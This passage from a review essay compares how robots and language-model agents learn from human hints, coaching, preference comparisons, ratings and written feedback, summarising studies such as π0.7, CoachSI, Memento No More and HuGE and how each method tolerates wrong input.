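One possible reason is that the agent in the recordings didn't always follow the feedback, so the trained agents never learned to obey it strictly. The test also mixed false statements with harmless ones, which may have made the advice easier to ignore.

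### Coaching a robot through a new task

*Coaching* means giving an agent step-by-step verbal instructions while it acts. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used coaching to teach a robot kitchen tasks that it couldn't complete by itself. Their model, released in April 2026 by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a successor to π0.5, one of the policies Xu and Wu tested. Its instructions can include both the whole task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and the current step, such as opening the fridge door. A person can supply the step and change it as the robot works.

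Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports a test in which a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the developers had not collected demonstrations. Given only the overall request, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

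The air fryer wasn't entirely new to the robot. After a long search of the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from outside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to say which tasks are really new.

The developers then trained a version of π0.7 on the coaching sessions. It learned to predict the coach's next instruction from what the robot saw, the overall task, and the instructions already given. This *high-level policy* replaced the coach, while the original model continued to produce the movements. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with the high-level policy as with a live coach, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements.

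What the high-level policy learns is close to a decomposition, but no goal test checks the whole plan before the robot moves.

### Did coaching raise success from 5% to 95%?

News reports said the success rate on the air fryer task rose from 5% to 95%, but they disagreed about the cause. Machine Herald's *Physical Intelligence Unveils π0.7, a Steerable Robot Foundation Model* (2026) credited coaching in plain language. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quoted a researcher named Shi, evidently Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, one of the paper's authors, who blamed the low success rate in an early experiment on the team's poor "prompt engineering". The rate rose after about half an hour of work on how to explain the task to the model.

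Ai and colleagues don't report this rise in the paper. They test coaching separately and report a success rate of 60% to 80% on tasks that were new or new to that robot. The rise is therefore an anecdote about better prompts and shouldn't count as a measured effect of coaching. Better prompts and coaching may overlap, since a better explanation of a task could include its steps, but rewriting a prompt before an attempt is different from talking a robot through it.

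The paper doesn't test wrong coaching, but another of its experiments suggests that π0.7 would probably follow it. In the training data, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a bin for dirty dishes. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 was much better than earlier models at putting the dishes in the trash.

### Keeping only the coaching that worked

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the coach and measured the results in much more detail. In simulated kitchens, two robot policies succeeded at 79.2% and 86.2% of single-skill tasks but often stalled on longer ones. In 97% of attempts where a robot had made no progress for 320 steps, it also made none in the next 320.

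Telling a stalled robot the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete the next sub-goal, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Most stalled robots stayed stuck even with the right instruction, yet Tao and colleagues conclude that the robots had the skills and lacked only the next step.

The content of the instruction mattered. Rewording the overall task made no clear difference, and naming the wrong step made the robots less likely to finish the task than keeping the original instruction did.

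The coach was Qwen3.8-27B, a model that can read images. It had a list of the steps in each task, such as putting a croissant in the pan and then turning on the stove to warm it. Before each short stretch of movement, the coach picked the first step the robot hadn't finished. It therefore didn't have to break the goal into steps itself, as a person giving hints would.

Tao and colleagues kept only the coached runs in which the robot completed the task. They replaced the step-by-step instructions in those runs with the overall task and trained one of the policies on them. They then tested it on 18 long tasks in kitchens that were not in their collected data. The robot had no coach during the test, except in the second row of the table.

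| Version of the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach present | 41.9% |
| After training on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| After training on its own successes | 51.9% |
| After training on coached successes, with a coach that saw only camera images | 56.8% |
| After training on coached successes, with a coach that read a description of every object's state | 59.3% |

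The last four rows all used the same amount of training data. The best result depended on information that is available in a simulator but not in a home, so 56.8% is the more realistic figure. The best version improved on 14 of the 18 tasks, some by a large margin. Success at filling a kettle, for example, rose from 18.3% to 70.0%.

The original policy did worse overall with the coach present, although the coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the robot would have failed alone. Those rescues added about 15 percentage points to the success rate. Since the rate still fell by 5.5 points, the robot must have lost about 20 points by failing attempts it had completed alone, which is more than 40% of those attempts. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a robot doesn't always succeed twice at the same task, but the coach evidently interrupted many attempts that were going well.

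Training only on successful attempts removes most of this damage. If the coach ruins an attempt, the robot fails and the attempt is left out of the training data. The success check works like the goal test in natural programming, and it also accepts attempts with pointless detours if the robot completes the task.

Replacing the coach's instructions in the training data also mattered. When Tao and colleagues kept the original wording, success was only 51.7%. The robot could already turn on a stove when told to, but it needed to learn to do this when told only that the croissant should be warm.

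π0.7 still needs a stream of instructions after training, although a program now writes them, while the policy in CoachSI needs only the overall task. The two studies seem to disagree about whether step-by-step instructions help during a task. The likely explanation is that π0.7 could barely do its new tasks alone, so coaching had few successes to spoil.

### Putting hints into a language model's weights

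Developers can also train hints into the weights of a language model, the numbers that determine how it responds. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, compare an agent that depends on written instructions to a person who can't form new memories and lives by notes. Their method uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the hints and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student until

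P_student(*a* | *s*) ≈ P_teacher(*a* | *s*, *h*)

where *s* is the task and everything that has happened so far, *h* is the hint, and *a* is the next action. The student learns to act as if it had read the hint.

In the first round, the hints described the available tools and gave general advice on how to use them. For later rounds, the researchers read failed attempts, described the recurring mistakes, and wrote a correction for each. For example, one agent had to list the institutions behind a scientific paper and repeated some, so the hint was "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." Another language model found the steps where an agent had made this kind of mistake. The teacher redid those steps with the hint, and the student learned from the new versions.

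The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B and tested it on ToolQA, a set of questions about databases and documents, and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks.

| Version of the agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with only the hints for the current kind of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Untrained, with the hints for all tasks | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| After round 1, without hints | 91.8% | 82.8% |
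| After round 2, without hints | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3, without hints | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Giving the untrained agent every hint at once made it worse, presumably because it had to find the relevant ones in a very long text. The trained agent didn't have to read this text, and on ToolQA it processed about 7% as much input. It also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in its training data, where it succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the untrained agent with all the hints.

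The later rounds took only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, on top of the much longer instructions from round 1. But the researchers wrote the hints themselves. A non-expert could easily write a reminder about duplicates, but would find it harder to work out from an agent's code that duplicates were the problem.

This method protects less well against false hints than CoachSI because the student copied all of the teacher's attempts, including those that failed. A false hint that changes the teacher's actions will therefore change the student's as well. The researchers avoided this by revising the first hints until they worked on the training tasks, which a person making a casual suggestion wouldn't do. They also tried a version that used only successful attempts and measured the student's errors differently, and it did slightly worse on ToolQA, at 96.7%.

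### Undoing a wrong hint

A hint that influences training is harder to undo than one in a prompt or a library, where someone can delete it. The studies didn't test ways of removing a bad hint, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Who gave the hints | Tests with wrong hints | How to undo an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from instructions (Goyal and colleagues) | Crowd workers who described an example route | None | Remove the extra reward and continue training |
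| Hints as observations (Jain and Grossmann) | A language model | Only the model's own mistakes | Stop showing the hints, or retrain with better ones |
| Feedback as observations (Xi and colleagues) | Programs and GPT-4 | Misleading feedback after training | Stop the feedback, or retrain with better feedback |
| π0.7 | A human coach | None | Correct the robot during the session, or remove the session and retrain the high-level policy |
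| CoachSI | A language model with a list of steps | Wrong steps given to stalled robots | Go back to the original policy and retrain without the bad runs |
| Hints in weights (Alakuijala and colleagues) | The researchers | None | Write a correction and train again, or go back to an earlier version |

With potential-based rewards, continued practice should eventually correct the error, because these rewards don't change which policy is best. The other methods don't guarantee this. A corrective round like those in *Memento No More* may fix a mistake, but someone must first notice it and describe it well enough for a program to find it.

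None of these experiments trained an agent on deliberately false hints from people. CoachSI would be a good place to test this, because researchers could put a wrong step in the coach's list and see how much of the error gets past the check for success.

Going back to an earlier version also removes everything the agent has learned since, including from other people. To remove one person's mistake and keep the rest, developers would need a record of which hints led to which training examples, and would have to retrain the agent without the bad examples. The person who gave the hint can't do that alone. Someone who names the wrong shelf while coaching a robot can correct the mistake on the spot, but after training, they may have to ask the developers to fix it.

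## How hints compare with ratings, corrections and demonstrations

Developers who train agents on human input usually ask people to rate what the agent did rather than give it hints. A person can rate an attempt without knowing how to improve it.

### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair, typically in three to five seconds.

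Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted, and the software took pairs of clips from its behavior for people to compare. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to score each moment so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. The agent's policy then trained to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the total scores of two clips, the reward model predicts

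P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

People sometimes pick the wrong clip, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. If the reward model scores one clip 5 points higher than another, this assumption raises the predicted chance that a person picks the worse clip from 0.7% to 5.6%, so a single mistake changes the model less.

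Agents learned most of the tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of people's time. One new behavior, a backflip, took about an hour. Backflips suit this method well because most people can recognize a good one but couldn't steer a robot through it or write a formula for it.

A hint in natural programming works differently in four ways:

| | Comparison | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| When the person speaks | After the agent has acted | Before the planner searches |
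| What changes | The reward model, and through it the policy | The order in which the planner tries plans |
| The most that one message can convey | 1 bit | About 13 bits, with 8,000 candidate plans |
| What catches an error | Other comparisons that disagree | The goal test |

The last difference matters most, because in preference learning the reward model is the agent's only definition of success. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, unlike mistakes that people share. If everybody prefers the fuller taco because the clip doesn't show that the meat is raw, the agent will learn to serve full tacos with raw meat.

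### How much one message can convey

A comparison between two options gives at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the number of candidates. Finding one plan among 8,000 equally likely ones takes log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits, and therefore at least 13 perfect comparisons. If 10% of answers are random, about 5% are wrong. Each comparison then gives at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum rises to about 18 comparisons.

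Most hints convey less than 13 bits. In the earlier example with 8,000 plans, the good hint made the right plan 400 times as likely, or 8.6 bits. The misleading hint made it 125 times less likely. If the learner is set to assume that 5% of comparisons are wrong, one wrong answer would make the right plan only ten times less likely. A hint can therefore do more good than a comparison, but also more harm.

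A demonstration can also single out one plan in 8,000, if the person can perform it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe written feedback as more informative than a score and easier to provide than a complete demonstration.

Counting bits leaves out what the information is about. A comparison shows what the person wants, while a hint suggests how to get it. A hint can also help before the agent's first attempt. With comparisons, if only one attempt in 8,000 succeeds, the agent may fail thousands of times before anyone has a success to prefer.

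### Treating every input as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put such different inputs on the same scale. They treat each one as a choice that the person made from a set of options, and therefore as evidence about what the person wants. The probability of choosing option *c* is

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c′*)))

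Here *r* is the reward function the robot is trying to infer, and *ψ*(*c*) is the robot behavior that option *c* stands for. The sum covers every option *c′* the person had. *β* is higher for people who choose the best option more reliably. With two clips and a *β* of 1, this becomes the sigmoid formula.

The robot reasons backward from the choice, giving more weight to reward functions that would have made it likely. To do that, it has to guess what the other options were:

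- For a demonstration, they are all the other routes the person could have shown.
- For a person who switches the robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on.
- For a push on the robot's arm, they are all the other pushes. The robot also has to work out how the rest of its movement should change to fit the push.
- For a sentence, they are the other things the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so.

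Ratings also need careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. A person might praise the robot's taco in the first week and complain about an identical one in the tenth, even though their taste hasn't changed.

A robot can combine several inputs by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward function is known. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative input when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

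The approach depends on a good model of the person, and with a bad one the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. People who give hints are hard to model because *β* allows for random mistakes but not for false beliefs. Suppose someone says "Get the meat from the fridge" when the fridge is empty. If the robot assumes that they know it is empty, it has to explain the request some other way, for example by inferring that they want the fridge open.

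### When to give instructions and when to explain

Even people who know all the facts have to decide which to mention. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared *instructions*, which name an action, with *descriptions*, which state what makes an action good or bad. In their mushroom-picking example, "take the spotted red one" is an instruction and "blue is worth −2" is a description.

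Which is more useful depends on how long the learner will have to act alone. If it will make *H* choices, starting with one the speaker can see, the average value of a sentence is

(1/*H*) × value now + (1 − 1/*H*) × value in later situations

When *H* is 1, only the present choice counts, and an instruction works best. When *H* is 4, later situations make up three quarters of the total. An instruction is useless in a patch without the mushroom it names, but a description still applies.

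In an online experiment, 99 people advised imaginary tourists by choosing a total of 2,772 sentences from menus. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions to tourists who would also visit other patches.

The researchers then tested how much simulated learners could gain from these sentences. A learner that took each sentence literally earned an average reward of 0.79 in later patches. One that also considered why the person had chosen the sentence, and how far ahead they were probably thinking, earned 0.94. It did slightly better than a learner that knew the true number of patches (0.93), because people didn't behave exactly as the theory predicts.

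A hint like "a taco is salsa and meat" resembles a description in that it stays true in a different kitchen. But each choice in the mushroom experiment took a single step, so the experiment can't show how well people explain a task with sub-goals. Participants also chose from ready-made sentences, which removes most of the vagueness of real speech.

### Comparisons that guide exploration but don't define success

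A reward normally has two functions, which are to define success and to guide the agent toward it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, separate them. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses people's judgments only as guidance:

1. People see two situations that the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal.
2. A network learns from their answers to estimate the distance to the goal.
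3. The robot returns to a situation it has reached before, usually one that seems close to the goal, and tries random actions from there.
4. The policy learns from recordings of everything the robot did. If the robot was heading for a cabinet but ended up at the microwave, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the microwave.

Step 4 does not use people's answers. A wrong answer may lead the robot to explore the wrong place, but what it learns there is still true.

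Torne and colleagues tested HuGE with 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who made 2,678 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. A set of 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned the task, and did better with the participants' answers than with answers calculated from a simple formula. The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, so they may have been more careful than paid strangers.

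The researchers tested the effect of wrong answers separately, using simulated people and a robot that had to find its way through four rooms. As they made the answers less accurate, the robot needed more practice but still learned to reach the goal. In one case, the errors made three places look like the goal, and HuGE explored all three and learned to reach each one. An agent that used the same estimate as its reward could have settled in one of the wrong places.

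Like natural programming, HuGE tolerates errors because the person's input affects only where it searches, but somebody still has to specify the goal correctly. If the person's answers are very poor, HuGE explores almost without direction, which may be too slow for a real robot. Torne and colleagues taught a real robot to draw the letter U by starting with five imperfect demonstrations. One person then made 150 comparisons over about six hours of training.

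### Judging each step or only the result

A person can rate the robot's finished taco or each step of making it. In the studies covered by *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents learn from language, step ratings work substantially better than ratings of the finished result. Step ratings show where the mistake is, but they cost more to collect, and in some tasks it isn't clear what makes a step correct.

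If an agent fails at a 12-step task such as making a taco, rating the result "bad taco" doesn't show which step went wrong first. Accurate ratings of each step would show this, but if a person misjudges 5% of steps, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 ratings is wrong. A non-expert may also mark down a step only because they would have done it differently, whereas rating only the result leaves the agent free to find its own method.

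Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare short clips almost as fast as single moments, and that the clips were much more helpful. But using these comparisons to score individual steps can be unreliable, which Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, blame for some failures of existing methods. Their own method trains the policy on whole clips and did better on simulated robot tasks. *SP3O* (2026) also learns from comparisons of clips, but without a reward model.

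Sub-goals may be a natural place to divide a task because people can easily judge whether one has been met. For example, a person can tell whether salsa is ready even if they can't judge the gripper movements used to make it.

### Feedback in words

People giving feedback in words can say that something is wrong, what is wrong, or how to fix it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured the value of each kind. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mostly about math and programming, and had another model insert an error, such as swapping cause and effect, and write the feedback. Two models then tried to repair the answers.

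| Feedback | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback helped more, especially with the weaker model. Even "that's wrong" was useful, so people who can see that a result is bad but not why may still be able to help.

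Feedback from real conversations also seemed to help, raising the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are rough, because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with a human check on this part of the data.

The same experiments exposed a problem with using language models as judges. In some of the cases with inserted errors, Gemini repaired the answer only when it had feedback. A stronger Gemini model preferred these repaired answers to the unrepaired ones just 55% of the time. Judges tended to miss the errors that the other model couldn't fix without feedback. An agent that relies on such a judge instead of a proper goal test could reject a person's correct advice.

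Biased judges may also explain some earlier doubts about user feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on user feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such feedback is more useful than it looks, but their models only revised answers and were not trained on the feedback, so the disagreement is unresolved.

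Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on it, using 14,000 real conversations. Their method compares how likely a model finds each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

advantage = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the answer. Training makes words with a positive advantage more likely and words with a negative one less likely. For example, if a user complains that they asked for only a yes or no, the extra words in the answer become less likely.

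The gains were modest, with Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test rising from 83.9% to 85.0%. When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, the model hardly changed. But the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model, and a convincing false correction would probably have the same effect as a true one. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

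Song and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring the answers that follow feedback. A small model attempts a problem, reads a larger model's criticism and tries again. Training then teaches it to give the second answer without seeing the criticism. The method compares the second answer's score with the average score of the first attempts. If the criticism leads to a wrong answer, training doesn't reinforce that answer.

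On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the small model began with a success rate of 5.8%. It reached 37.3% after training on scores alone and 80.2% with this method, which uses criticism from a much larger model. A version that learned to predict the criticism reached 88.0%. On a set of math problems, the three methods reached 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%. The model had no feedback during these tests. When the researchers replaced the criticism with only "correct" or "incorrect", the model did worse. Because the criticism didn't come from non-experts, the results don't show how well their comments would work.

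*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses no scores. The model learns directly which answers go with which comments. This keeps details that a score would lose, but it also removes an independent check on whether the comments are right.

### What each kind of input teaches

Some of the entries on error are inferences from how the methods work, because few of these studies tested deliberately wrong input from people.

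| Input | What it teaches | How it tolerates error |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, with a planner and a goal test | How a goal might break up | Well, if the test is sound and there is time to search |
| Instruction that the agent simply follows | What to do now | Poorly, because the agent carries out the mistake |
| Description | What makes an action good or bad | Poorly if the agent trusts it, because one false statement affects many later choices |
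| Demonstration | A complete way to do the task | Poorly if the agent only copies it, better if the agent goes on practicing |
| Correction | What was wrong with an attempt, and sometimes how to fix it | Well if something checks the new attempt, poorly if nothing does |
| Comparison used as a reward | What the person wants | Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared ones become part of the goal |
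| Comparison used to guide exploration | Where to look next | Well, though learning takes longer |
| Rating of the result | Whether the attempt was good enough | Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but changing expectations can mislead the agent |
| Rating of each step | Where the attempt went wrong | Less well, because there are more chances to be wrong and a valid but unfamiliar method may get low marks |
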